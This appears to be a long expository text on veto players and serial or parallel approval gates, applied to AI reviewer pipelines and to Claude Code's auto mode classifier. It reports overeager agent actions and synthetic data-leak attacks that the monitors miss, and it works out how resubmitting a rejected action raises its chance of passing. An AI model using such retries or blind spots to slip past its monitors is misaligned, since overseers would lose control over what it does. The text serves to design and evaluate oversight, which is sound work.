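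If a president who wants 90 takes over, the interval runs from 41 to 67. It is as wide as before, and the calculation doesn't use the senators' party labels. The model can therefore explain why unified government made so little difference in Mayhew's data. It can also explain why new presidents often begin with a burst of laws. The policy at 38 was stuck under the old president but is now outside the interval, so legislators can change it.

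Polarisation widens the interval. Suppose the 50 senators on the left all come to want 20 and the 50 on the right all come to want 80. Senator 34 now wants 20 and senator 60 wants 80, so with a president who wants 10, the interval runs from 20 to 80. It has grown from 26 points to 60, although the number of senators and the voting rules haven't changed.

Krehbiel's model leaves out some ways party control matters. The Senate can pass certain budget bills by simple majority, as it did in July 2025, when the vice-president broke a tie to pass a large tax and spending bill 51 to 50. A president from the other party could have vetoed that bill, so divided government can make a great difference for such laws.

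### Two unanimity rules

Comparing how many laws different countries pass doesn't show whether the voting rule or something else about each country caused the difference. Another kind of evidence comes from single legislatures that changed their voting rule or kept a bad one for a long time.

Tsebelis uses the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, as an example of what happens when vetoes disappear. The European Community's treaties already allowed some decisions by qualified majority, but under the Luxembourg compromise the member governments had in practice decided unanimously. The Act restored qualified-majority voting for most of the laws that a single market required. Blocking such a law now took at least three of the twelve governments instead of one. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of new laws followed and that the governments completed the single market within five years.

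The governments may have been ready to pass those laws anyway. In 1985, before the Act, they had endorsed about 300 measures for the single market, to be completed by the end of 1992. The Act also needed every government's consent, so each chose to give up its veto, probably because it already wanted the market. The best evidence that the voting rule mattered is that the Act left taxation under unanimity, and progress there was much slower. This comparison is imperfect, because governments also disagreed more about taxes.

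The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had a more extreme unanimity rule, the liberum veto. Any deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the session had passed. A deputy first broke up a session this way in 1652. Roughly a third of the Sejms between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, and under Augustus III, who reigned for the last thirty of those years, only one session succeeded. The Sejm abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

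The rule alone cannot explain this record, because the Sejm had expected unanimity long before 1652 and had usually achieved it through bargaining. By the eighteenth century, rival noble families were using the veto against one another, and foreign powers were paying deputies to break up sessions. Unanimity made this cheap, since a foreign government had to bribe only one deputy instead of half the chamber. The Commonwealth's weak army and three powerful neighbours also contributed to the partitions, although the veto had helped to keep the army weak by blocking taxes.

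Each veto was also unusually damaging. An ordinary veto stops one action, but a Polish deputy who objected to a single bill could undo the whole session's work.

### Who has a veto and what they want

Ganghof's main objection is that researchers have too much freedom to decide who the veto players are. If a strong government makes concessions, for example, a researcher can divide it into several veto players after the fact, and the theory will seem to explain the concessions. Ganghof finds this problem in a study of British pension reform. He also notes that published indices include from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so at least one index is likely to correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain.

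The German upper house, the Bundesrat, illustrates the difficulty. Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and reform policy*, notes that only about half of German laws need its approval, and that governments split bills so that part of a reform can pass without it. When the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, the states it controlled had 35 of the 69 votes. By late 2001 they had 20, but the opposition's 31 were not a majority either. The other 18 belonged to states with mixed coalitions, which had agreed to abstain whenever their parties disagreed. Approval required a majority of all the votes, so abstentions had the same effect as votes against, and the Bundesrat could block a bill without a majority opposing it.

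It is just as hard to find out what veto players want. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found smaller cuts in countries with more than one veto player, and Tsebelis counted this as support for his theory. He noted that the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand made large cuts even though Labour parties do not normally favour lower taxes for the rich.

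Ganghof replies that these governments must have changed their minds about which tax rates would serve their goals. If so, other veto players in the same countries may have changed their minds too, in which case the number of veto players would not have mattered. Australia's Senate could reject tax bills, so the country in fact had a second veto player. Ganghof doubts that such tests could ever refute the theory, because its defenders could blame a negative result on poor measures of what the parties wanted.

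His third problem is that two veto players with the same policy preferences may use their vetoes differently. An opposition party may reject a policy it likes because voters would credit the government for it. The party in the earlier example wanted a sales tax of 4% and would accept anything between 0% and 8%. If it fears helping the government, it may insist on a larger gain and accept only rates within, say, 2.4 points of its ideal, which is between 1.6% and 6.4%.

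Some veto players have an incentive to avoid obstruction. Ganghof points out that the small parties which often hold the balance in the Australian Senate have no prospect of governing, so they gain little from making the government fail. They also worry about looking obstructive. Researchers miss this difference if they only count veto players, because such a party and a hostile opposition party each count as one.

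### Bargaining and vetocracy

The theory treats each decision separately, but legislators usually meet again. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) shows that repeated interaction can reverse the theory's predictions. The paper calls a policy adaptable if it responds well to economic shocks, and stable if it does not change for other reasons.

In a two-period model, the veto players in the first period can make a policy impossible to change in the second. This protects them from successors with other preferences, but it also prevents a response to a shock. When there are more veto players, each is more likely to hold a veto again in the second period and so has less reason to make the policy unchangeable. In a second model, which repeats indefinitely, extra veto players can make breaking a cooperative agreement less attractive. In both models, therefore,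 a country with more veto players can adapt better.

Tommasi and colleagues also compared countries and found neither the expected trade-off between stability and adaptability nor a negative relationship between veto players and adaptability. They cite Chile as both more stable and more adaptable than Argentina. They describe the evidence on veto players as preliminary, and correlations of this kind cannot show that repeated bargaining was the cause. They also define stability differently from Tsebelis, who uses the term for the difficulty of making any change at all. They nevertheless argue that extra vetoes do less harm when the people who hold them expect to need one another's agreement later.

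Francis Fukuyama takes the more pessimistic view in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014). He popularised the word "vetocracy" for a system in which so many groups can block decisions that the government can no longer act for the country as a whole. He counts courts and interest groups among these blockers, along with the president and Congress, and argues that the American system became much less workable as the parties moved apart.

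James Curry and Frances Lee dispute the claim that polarisation has made Congress unable to legislate across party lines, finding in *The Limits of Party* (2020) that most new laws still passed with substantial support from both parties. In *Kludgeocracy in America* (2013), Steven Teles accepts that there are many veto points but compares them to toll booths. Those who control them often let a bill through in return for an exemption or a programme of their own, which makes policy complicated but does not prevent it. Fukuyama's term "vetocracy" is also very broad. An interest group that persuades a senator to object has influence but is not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, and counting influential groups does not measure how much anyone can block.

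Designers of approval gates can conclude only that the number of reviewers is a poor guide to how much a pipeline will block, because the distance between the reviewers' standards also matters. In Krehbiel's model, polarisation more than doubled the gridlock interval without adding a veto player. In Europe, distance between parties reduced reforms most clearly where every party had a real veto. The size of these effects won't carry over to AI reviewers, which do not run for office and may not remember earlier cases.

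Political scientists have to use manifestos and expert surveys to infer what a party would accept, but the designer can test a new reviewer directly. Before giving it a veto, the designer can run it on past proposals and count how many it would block that every existing reviewer approved. The veto would have changed nothing in those cases if the count is zero, while a high count means it would add a real constraint, whether because the reviewer applies a stricter standard or because it makes mistakes.

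## How errors add up when every gate must approve

When every reviewer must approve an action, adding reviewers blocks more acceptable actions, even if they all want the same outcome, because each reviewer makes mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz showed how these mistakes combine in a model circulated in 1984 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986. They wanted to compare centrally planned economies with markets, but noted that the model also applies inside a large company.

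In the model, two identical reviewers judge projects. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau approve it. In a polyarchy, two firms decide independently, so a project that one firm rejects can still go ahead at the other. In electrical terms, a hierarchy puts its reviewers in series, as does any chain of approval gates, and a polyarchy puts them in parallel.

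Suppose each reviewer passes a given project with probability *p* and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. In series, they pass it with probability *p*². In parallel, the first reviewer passes it with probability *p*. If the first rejects it, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the second passes it with probability *p*. The total probability of passing is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*).

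The reviewer in the thousand-action example approved 95% of acceptable actions and 20% of harmful ones. A second reviewer of the same quality would change those figures as follows:

| | One reviewer | Both must approve | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions that pass | 95% | 90.25% | 99.75% |
| Harmful actions that pass | 20% | 4% | 36% |

Suppose each gate independently approves a project with probability *p*. Two gates in series both approve it with probability *p*², and at least one of two parallel gates approves it with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Unless *p* is exactly 0 or 1, the first is smaller than *p* and the second is larger. This holds for good and bad projects alike, so the series rejects more good projects than a single gate does, and the parallel form accepts more bad ones, wherever one draws the line between good and bad.

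Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives an example of a good project that was saved by parallel review. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, which later became a classic, before one of them reversed its decision and accepted it. If publication had required every journal's approval, the first rejection would have been final.

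### Second chances and second hurdles

Two reviewers in series reach the same decision as two in parallel unless one approves and the other rejects, which Sah and Stiglitz call a mixed review. The series arrangement blocks every project with a mixed review and the parallel arrangement accepts every one, so which is better depends on whether those projects are worth doing on average.

Let *p* now be the chance that a reviewer approves a good project, and *q* the chance that it approves a bad one. A good project gets a mixed review with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and a bad one with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, the parallel form earns more when

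*p*(1 − *p*) > *q*(1 − *q*), which is the same as (*p* − *q*)(1 − *p* − *q*) > 0.

Any reviewer with some ability approves good projects more often than bad ones, so *p* − *q* is positive and the condition reduces to *p* + *q* < 1. This means the reviewer must reject good projects (probability 1 − *p*) more often than it approves bad ones (probability *q*). When it does, a second chance corrects more mistakes than it causes.

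Take 100 good projects that each gain 1 and 100 bad ones that each lose 1:

| Each reviewer approves | Both must approve | One reviewer | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of good, 10% of bad | 36 − 1 = 35 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 84 − 19 = 65 |
| 90% of good, 40% of bad | 81 − 16 = 65 | 90 − 40 = 50 | 99 − 64 = 35 |

The payoff with one reviewer is always exactly halfway between the payoffs of the two arrangements with two reviewers. If each reviewer independently approves with probability *p*, adding a second in parallel, where either can approve, raises the chance of approval by *p*(1 − *p*), and adding one in series, where both must approve, lowers it by the same amount. Ignoring the cost of reviewing, a second independent reviewer therefore improves the result under one rule and worsens it equally under the other, unless the two rules tie.

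Good and bad actions are rarely equally common or equally important. If they were, the series would do better in the thousand-action example, because *p* + *q* is 0.95 + 0.20, or 1.15. But the example has 980 acceptable actions and only 20 harmful ones. About 93 of the acceptable actions and 6.4 of the harmful ones would get mixed reviews, so blocking all of these makes sense only if a harmful action is at least 14.5 times as bad as the loss of an acceptable one.

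The same arithmetic applies if actions go ahead unless a reviewer vetoes them. When one veto is enough to stop an action, every reviewer still has to let it pass, so its chance of going ahead is again *p*². Sah and Stiglitz note that the two systems need different communication, since a reviewer with a veto must tell the others what it has rejected. If a reviewer fails to respond, an approval gate blocks the action, while a veto system lets it through.

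### Adding gates to the thousand actions

Suppose the company in that example keeps adding gates, each with a reviewer of the same quality whose errors are independent of the others'.

| Gates | Harmful actions that go ahead | Acceptable actions blocked | Acceptable actions blocked per harmful one caught, at the last gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 96 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 140 | 69 |
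| 4 | 0.03 | 182 | 328 |

Three gates let through 0.16 harmful actions per thousand proposals, or about one in 6,250. They also block about 140 of the 980 acceptable actions. The third gate catches only 0.64 harmful actions, because the first two have already stopped nearly all of them, but it still receives 884 acceptable actions and blocks 44. About one in 70 of the third gate's rejections is correct.

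The last column grows by a factor of 4.75 with each gate, because acceptable actions pass with probability 0.95 and harmful ones with probability 0.20. Harmful actions therefore make up a smaller share of what reaches the next gate, so a gate that works well makes the next one less useful.

Csaszar (2012) mentions in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If each of 40 independent reviews could stop a proposal and passed 98% of the good ones, only 45% of good proposals would get through all 40.

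### When to stop adding gates

The earlier condition for adding one gate extends to any number of gates. As before, *b* is the base rate, *m* and *f* are the miss and false-alarm rates, and *H* and *C* are the losses from a miss and a false alarm.

The harmful actions that reach gate *n* are those that every earlier gate missed, a share *b m*ⁿ⁻¹ of all proposals. The gate catches a fraction 1 − *m* of them and saves *H* each time. The acceptable actions that reach it are a share (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹. It blocks a fraction *f* of those and loses *C* each time. Gate *n* is therefore worth adding only if

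*b m*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *m*)*H* > (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹ *f C*.

With the example's numbers, *H* must be more than 3.06 × 4.75ⁿ⁻¹ times as large as *C*. The number of gates worth having depends on how much worse a harmful action is:

| *H* divided by *C* | Gates worth having | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 3 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 37% |

A catastrophic miss can therefore justify many gates, even if they reject more than a third of the acceptable work. But making the harm ten times worse adds only about one and a half gates, because each gate removes 80% of what is left. Catastrophic proposals are also likely to be much rarer than 2%. If only one proposal in 100,000 were catastrophic, a harm a million times worse than a false alarm would justify four gates instead of nine.

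The rule leaves out the cost of running the reviewers. The cost per harmful action caught also rises steeply with each added gate. The first gate makes about 63 reviews for each harmful action it catches, and the third makes nearly 1,400. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz work out the best number of reviewers for several kinds of organisation, and how that number changes with the quality of the proposals and the reviewers' ability.

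Improving a reviewer can help more than adding another. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's auto mode had a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate. If a harmful action were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it would be worth using four independent gates of that quality, if they were available. Together they would block under 2% of acceptable actions, compared with 14% for the three weaker gates in the table.

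In Ji and colleagues' test of the same gate, however, the reviewer approved about 70% of the harmful actions it examined on ambiguous requests and 68% of the acceptable ones, too small a difference to show that it could tell them apart. Each such gate in a stack would block about 30% of the actions that reached it and leave the same mixture of harmful and acceptable actions among the rest. The stopping rule then gives no sensible place to stop, because if one gate is worth having, so is the next, until nothing gets through. When the reviewer cannot judge a class of action, the designer has to either decide whether to allow that class at all or find a reviewer that can judge it.

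All these figures assume independent errors. Two reviewers that share a base model are likely to miss some of the same harmful actions, so the second gate would catch fewer than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that every gate has the same error rates, although a designer could make some gates stricter than others.

Extra reviewers could do more good if approval did not have to be unanimous. Sah cites a theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon that enough unreliable components, in the right arrangement, make a completely reliable system. He considers it of little practical use to organisations because it requires infinitely many components. A plain series of gates cannot become completely reliable even in theory, because with enough gates it blocks everything. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (2001) finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually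 inefficient, which leaves room for intermediate rules such as a majority vote.

### Reviewers who adjust to the structure

So far, each reviewer has applied the same standard whatever the others do. But a reviewer who knows that a colleague will also check the decision may be more lenient. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each reviewer gets a noisy estimate of a project's profit and chooses a cut-off, the lowest estimate at which to approve the project. They find that reviewers in series choose a lower cut-off than reviewers in parallel.

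A firm in parallel knows that nobody will recheck its approvals and that some of the projects it receives have already been rejected by the other firm, although it cannot tell which. In a series, the lower bureau can rely on the higher one to catch some mistakes, and the higher bureau knows that every project it sees has already passed once. When the standards were fixed, the parallel form always accepted more good projects than the series. That may no longer be true if firms and bureaus adjust their standards to what they know.

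Sah and Stiglitz work through an example with a simple kind of estimation error. In one version, a reviewer using the strictest useful standard approves half of the good projects and none of the bad ones, while a reviewer using the most lenient useful standard approves all of the good ones and half of the bad ones. Suppose that 40 of 200 projects are good, and that good and bad projects are equally important. Two strict firms in parallel approve 30 good projects and no bad ones. The best result for two bureaus in series is 20 good projects and no bad ones, with one strict bureau and one lenient bureau that contributes nothing.

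If 160 of the 200 projects are good, all the reviewers do best by being lenient. Both arrangements then approve every good project, but the series approves only 10 bad ones while the parallel form approves 30, so the series is better. With fixed standards, the parallel form was better when good projects were plentiful, because more of the projects with mixed reviews were worth accepting. Which arrangement is better may therefore depend on whether reviewers can adapt their standards.

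Piezunka and Schilke (2023), in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, argue that a voting rule both combines individual votes and changes how people vote, and that these two effects work against each other. An earlier version, *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020), reports two laboratory experiments in which people voted more conservatively when a proposal needed fewer votes to pass. The effect was stronger among those who thought they knew less than the other voters.

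An extra gate may therefore block less and protect less than the multiplication suggests. Suppose each reviewer in the thousand-action example relaxed after learning about a second gate, and its miss rate rose from 20% to 45%. The two gates together would miss about 20% of harmful actions, the same share that one careful reviewer missed alone. This effect should not arise in an AI reviewer that has fixed instructions and no information about the other gates, but it might in one whose instructions mention a later human check. A designer can test for it by running the reviewer with and without that mention.

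### Proposers who change what they submit

Gates also affect what people propose. In their 1984 version, Sah and Stiglitz consider inventors who can produce more good projects only by producing fewer bad ones. An inventor who earns nothing from a rejected project will compare the chances that good and bad projects are approved. With one reviewer from the thousand-action example, a good project is 4.75 times as likely to pass as a bad one. It is about 23 times as likely when two reviewers must both approve, and only 2.8 times as likely when either can approve alone. Requiring both approvals therefore gives such an inventor the strongest reason to submit good projects.

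The result can reverse if inventors also gain something from every project they invent, whether or not it is accepted. The parallel form then attracts more good projects if *p* + *q* is below 1 and this fixed gain is large enough. For reviewers who approve 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the fixed gain must exceed a fifth of the bonus for acceptance.

Requiring approvals in series also makes proposing projects less rewarding. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy would have to pay more for each accepted project to get the same effort from inventors. Sah expects the damage to be worst for unfamiliar projects, which reviewers find hard to judge and to explain to one another. He warns that too few innovations may get through when technical, marketing and financial departments can each veto them. If reviewers nearly always reject unfamiliar ideas, researchers will stop producing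 them, however profitable they might have been.

A gate's records contain only the proposals that somebody made, so they don't show the loss from proposals that people held back. A planning model that learns from the gate's rejections might likewise stop proposing unusual but acceptable actions. The gate's false-alarm rate would then seem to improve while the pipeline did less useful work.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that no reviewer sees the same project twice, but many AI agents can resubmit an action after a rejection. If a reviewer's errors vary independently from one attempt to the next, three attempts at the same harmful action raise its chance of approval from 20% to 49%. Retries work like gates in parallel, where one approval is enough. Two gates in series that each allow three attempts would let through 24% of harmful actions, more than the 20% that would pass one gate with a single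 attempt. To avoid this, a pipeline can record rejected actions and require a real change before reviewing them again.

### Evidence from mutual funds

The model is hard to test because organisations seldom keep records of the good projects they turned down. Csaszar tested it on American mutual funds, which have to disclose their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can see which stocks a fund bought, which it passed over and how both performed afterwards. He studied 153,457 purchases by 609 stock funds between late 2004 and early 2007, and describes the study as the first large-sample test of the theory.

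Csaszar used reports by the investment research firm Morningstar to find out how each fund made decisions. Of the funds, 324 had a single manager each. In 233, several managers decided together, and he treated these as requiring unanimity. In the other 52, several managers could each buy stocks on their own, as in the parallel form.

Csaszar counted a purchase as a mistake if the stock did worse in the next quarter than the average of the stocks the fund might have bought. Passing over a stock counted as a mistake if it did at least as well as that average. Csaszar then compared the size of both kinds of mistake with those of 100,000 random portfolios and gave the result as a standardised score, where a higher score means larger mistakes.

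| | Stocks bought per quarter | Good stocks missed (score) | Bad stocks bought (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers decide together | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| One manager | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Each manager decides alone | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Funds whose managers decided alone bought more stocks, missed fewer good ones and bought more bad ones than funds whose managers decided together. All three differences were statistically significant and remained so after Csaszar controlled for the fund's size, its parent company's size, its market risk and its type of investment. The effects on errors were small, and decision structure by itself explained less than 1% of the variation in either kind of error.

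Structure did not change the total error. The two scores add up to roughly zero in every row, as they would for stocks picked at random. Share prices are very hard to predict, so managers can barely tell good stocks from bad ones. Changing the rule for combining their judgements therefore mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Csaszar suggests this is why most funds choose the cheapest structure, a single manager.

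There are other possible explanations. Managers who each fill their own part of a portfolio will tend to buy more stocks in total, even if they are no less strict. And because Csaszar compared each fund with random portfolios of the same size, a fund whose stocks were more volatile could seem to make more of one error and fewer of the other, since its gains and losses would be larger. Almost no fund changed its structure during the period, so he could not observe the same managers under two rules. One result does favour his interpretation. Structure had no significant effect on errors in selling, which fund managers told him was semi-automatic and involved much less deliberation.

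For approval gates, the most relevant comparison is between one manager and several who must agree. Csaszar found no significant difference between them in the number of stocks bought or in either kind of error. If two independent managers each approved half of the stocks they considered, requiring both to approve would cut purchases by half. But managers who work together probably discuss a stock before they decide, so their judgements are unlikely to be independent, and some may defer to a colleague. A fund also has money to invest, so a manager who vetoes one stock usually has to accept another. A gate in a pipeline of AI roles can reject a proposal without approving anything in its place, so extra approvals may be more restrictive there than in these funds.

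## Dividing an error budget among the stages of a review cascade

The gates in the last section all had the same error rates, and any of them could block an action alone. A designer can instead make some stages stricter than others and choose which cases reach the later stages. In a review cascade, one stage's verdict determines whether the next stage reviews the case, and the total error depends on which verdict ends the review.

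In a reject cascade, a block is final and an approval sends the action to the next stage. An action goes ahead only if every stage approves it, so false alarms accumulate, as they do with identical gates in series. In a confirm cascade, an approval is final and a flag sends the action to the next stage. The cascade blocks an action only if every stage flags it, so misses accumulate. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the stages of a confirm cascade are in parallel, because any one of them can approve the action.

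Suppose that a cheap first stage misses 5% of harmful actions and flags 10% of acceptable ones. A stronger second stage then misses 10% of the harmful actions it receives and blocks 5% of the acceptable ones. The two stages together catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of harmful actions, so they miss 14.5%. They block 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of acceptable actions. In the thousand-action example, this gives:

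| | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 980 |
| Flagged by stage one | 19 | 98 |
| Blocked by stage two | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Go ahead | 2.9 | 975.1 |

More than three-quarters of the blocks are correct, compared with a quarter for the single gate in that example. Stage two reviews only 117 of the thousand actions, so it can be slow and expensive.

If the same two reviewers formed a reject cascade with the same error rates, the totals would swap, to 0.5% misses and 14.5% false alarms. For every thousand actions reviewed, the reject cascade would stop 2.8 more harmful ones and block 137 more acceptable ones. It is the better choice only if missing a harmful action is at least 49 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one.

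These products assume that the stages make independent mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers AI systems that test networks for weaknesses, uses likelihood ratios. A stage's likelihood ratio is the chance that it flags a harmful action divided by the chance that it flags an acceptable one. In the example, stage one has a ratio of 9.5 and stage two a ratio of 18, which multiply to 171. If stage two repeats stage one's mistakes on the actions stage one flagged, its ratio on those cases falls to 1, so it adds nothing and all 98 flagged acceptable actions stay blocked. A designer therefore has to measure stage two on cases that stage one has flagged, because a random sample would hide this problem.

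### Equal shares

Computer vision engineers set error targets for each stage of a cascade long before anyone put gates between AI models. The face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 tests a huge number of small patches of an image, and each stage either discards a patch as not a face or passes it on. To keep 90% of faces through ten stages, each stage has to keep 99%, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. But each stage can pass 30% of non-faces, and only about six in a million will get through all ten.

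If faces stand for acceptable actions, this is a reject cascade that splits a 10% false-alarm budget equally among its stages. An approval pipeline could do the same. Suppose a company is willing to block 2% of acceptable actions and wants four stages. Each stage's false-alarm rate *f* must satisfy (1 − *f*)⁴ = 0.98, so *f* is about 0.504%. Simply dividing 2% by four gives 0.5%, which is close enough.

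Viola and Jones used a cascade in their face detector mainly to save time. They compared ten small stages with one large classifier that used the same total number of image features. Accuracy differed little, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast. Nearly all image patches are non-faces, so rejecting them in the early stages avoids most of the work. The full detector had 38 stages, and the first used only two features to reject about half of the non-faces.

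A pipeline of AI roles has the opposite mix from the face detector, because most proposed actions are acceptable. In a reject cascade, nearly every action goes through every stage, so the design saves little time. A confirm cascade saves as much time as the face detector did, because most actions leave after the fast first stage.

*Towards Optimal Training of Cascaded Detectors* (Brubaker, Mullin and Rehg, 2006) identifies two weaknesses in giving each stage an equal share of the error budget. The designer has to fix the number of stages in advance, and the fixed targets prevent a stage from greatly reducing one error by slightly increasing the other.

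### Where one more false alarm buys the most

In a reject cascade, the overall miss rate is the product of the stages' miss rates. Halving any stage's miss rate halves the overall rate, whether the stage goes from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. The designer should therefore allow the next false alarm at the stage where it reduces the miss rate by the largest proportion.

Write *fᵢ* for the false-alarm rate of stage *i* and *mᵢ* for its miss rate, which falls as *fᵢ* rises. When the budget is small, the total false-alarm rate is roughly the sum of the *fᵢ*. At the best split, the quantity

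−(1/*mᵢ*) × d*mᵢ*/d*fᵢ*

is the same for every stage in use. If it were larger at one stage, moving a little of the budget there would reduce the overall miss rate. The condition identifies the best split when each stage has diminishing returns and the stages err independently.

Suppose that two stages share a false-alarm budget of 2%. Stage A is a crude filter and stage B is a capable reviewer. The miss rates are invented:

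| A's false alarms | B's false alarms | A's misses | B's misses | Harmful actions that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 100% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 50% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 40% | 6% | 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 34% | 12% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The equal split lets through 2.4% of harmful actions. Another half a point of false alarms would reduce that total more at B than at A, because it would cut B's misses by a third (from 6% to 4%) but A's by only 15% (from 40% to 34%). Moving half a point from A to B lowers the total to 2.0%. Moving the rest as well would raise it to 3.0%, because B's misses would fall by a quarter while A's doubled.

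Compared with equal shares, this division removes only a sixth of the misses. Giving the larger share to the wrong stage has a bigger effect, raising the total from 2.4% to 4.1%. In a confirm cascade, the roles of the two errors are reversed, so the designer has a budget of misses and should allocate it where it reduces false alarms by the largest proportion.

Luo (2005), *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers*, sets all the thresholds of Viola and Jones's detector jointly and reports that one of its two algorithms greatly improved the detector's performance. A related patent, Luo (2008), *Classifier Performance*, describes a search of this kind that changes one threshold at a time by a small step, each time picking the stage with the best trade-off between the two errors. A general optimisation method then adjusts all the thresholds together.

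One version minimises log *f* − *h* log *d*, where *f* is the share of non-faces the detector accepts, *d* is the share of faces it keeps and *h* is the weight on keeping faces. The logarithms turn products into sums, so each stage adds its own term. If the stages are independent, a designer who has chosen *h* can tune each stage separately.

### Measuring a small share

A designer can divide an error budget only as finely as testers can measure each stage's error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a stage blocks at most 0.5% of acceptable actions, a tester would have to run it on 598 of them with no blocks. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) measured false alarms on 35 correct code changes, and acknowledges that this makes its false-alarm limits coarse. One wrong rejection in 35 is a rate of 2.9%, and even with none, the true rate could be as high as about 8% at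 the same confidence level.

Measurement errors also build up from stage to stage. Brubaker and colleagues simulated this by drawing many possible true rates for each stage, all consistent with its validation results, and multiplying them across stages. For a cascade of twenty stages, the overall rates varied considerably even with 1,000 examples of each class. Designers who use equal shares can allow for this error by setting stricter targets than they need, but they may have to reset them whenever the number of stages changes. Brubaker and colleagues instead chose thresholds that made the whole cascade likely to meet its goal.

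### The two stages of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a confirm cascade. It launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). File reads, searches and edits inside the user's project skip the cascade. When Anthropic described the design, both stages used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both stages receive the same shortened record, which contains only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The fast filter answers yes or no in a single token (a word or part of one), without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model receives the same text again, with the final instruction changed to request careful reasoning. Because the text is otherwise identical, the system can reuse most of the processing from the first call.

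Anthropic tested the filter and the full cascade on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms: 10,000 real actions | Misses: 52 real overeager actions | Misses: 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second row implies that the reasoning stage blocks about 5% of the acceptable actions it receives and misses about 11% of the overeager ones. These rates are close to those in the worked example at the start of this section. The reasoning stage contributes about 10 of the 17 percentage points, more than the filter does.

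The result for overeager actions is the weakest of the three, because with only 52 of them the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this set, so the 6.6% probably makes the filter look better than it is. That figure may be an average over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions, but Anthropic does not explain it. The 10,000 ordinary actions are a much larger sample, but they all came from Anthropic's own employees, and other users may ask for different things.

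Anthropic presents the two stages as a way to get the accuracy of careful reasoning without using it on every action. It gives no error rates for the reasoning stage alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the filter reduces accuracy.

The reasoning stage also reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. In the thousand-action example, adding it to the filter would spare about 79 acceptable actions and let through about two more harmful ones. That is worthwhile unless letting a harmful action through is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one action in a thousand were harmful, the threshold would be nearly 800 times. Anthropic doesn't report how common overeager actions are, so its figures aren't enough to determine whether adding the stage is worthwhile.

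A designer can also reduce misses by giving the reviewer better information. In August 2026, Anthropic described a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic does not say whether false alarms rose, so part of the improvement could have come from a stricter classifier.

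### From single actions to whole tasks

An error rate per action can look negligible and still matter over a long task. If each action has a 0.4% chance of a false block, independently of the others, a task with 200 reviewed actions escapes without one with probability 0.996²⁰⁰, or 45%. The chance of at least one false block is therefore about 55%:

| Reviewed actions in the task | Chance of at least one false block at 0.4% each |
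|---|---|
| 50 | 18% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 500 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

The classifier could block only about one acceptable action in 3,900 if the chance of wrongly blocking at least one in 200 were to come down to 5%. Misses also compound. If an agent attempted five overeager actions during a task and the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 61% of the time.

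A false block in auto mode usually does not end the task, because the agent can try another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Anthropic's system hands over to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. If errors are independent and the two stages together wrongly block 0.4% of actions, false alarms alone would produce three blocks in a row in only about one 200-action task in 80,000. With the fast filter alone, which wrongly blocks 8.5%, this would happen in about one task in ten. The reasoning stage therefore makes a much greater difference to long tasks than to single actions.

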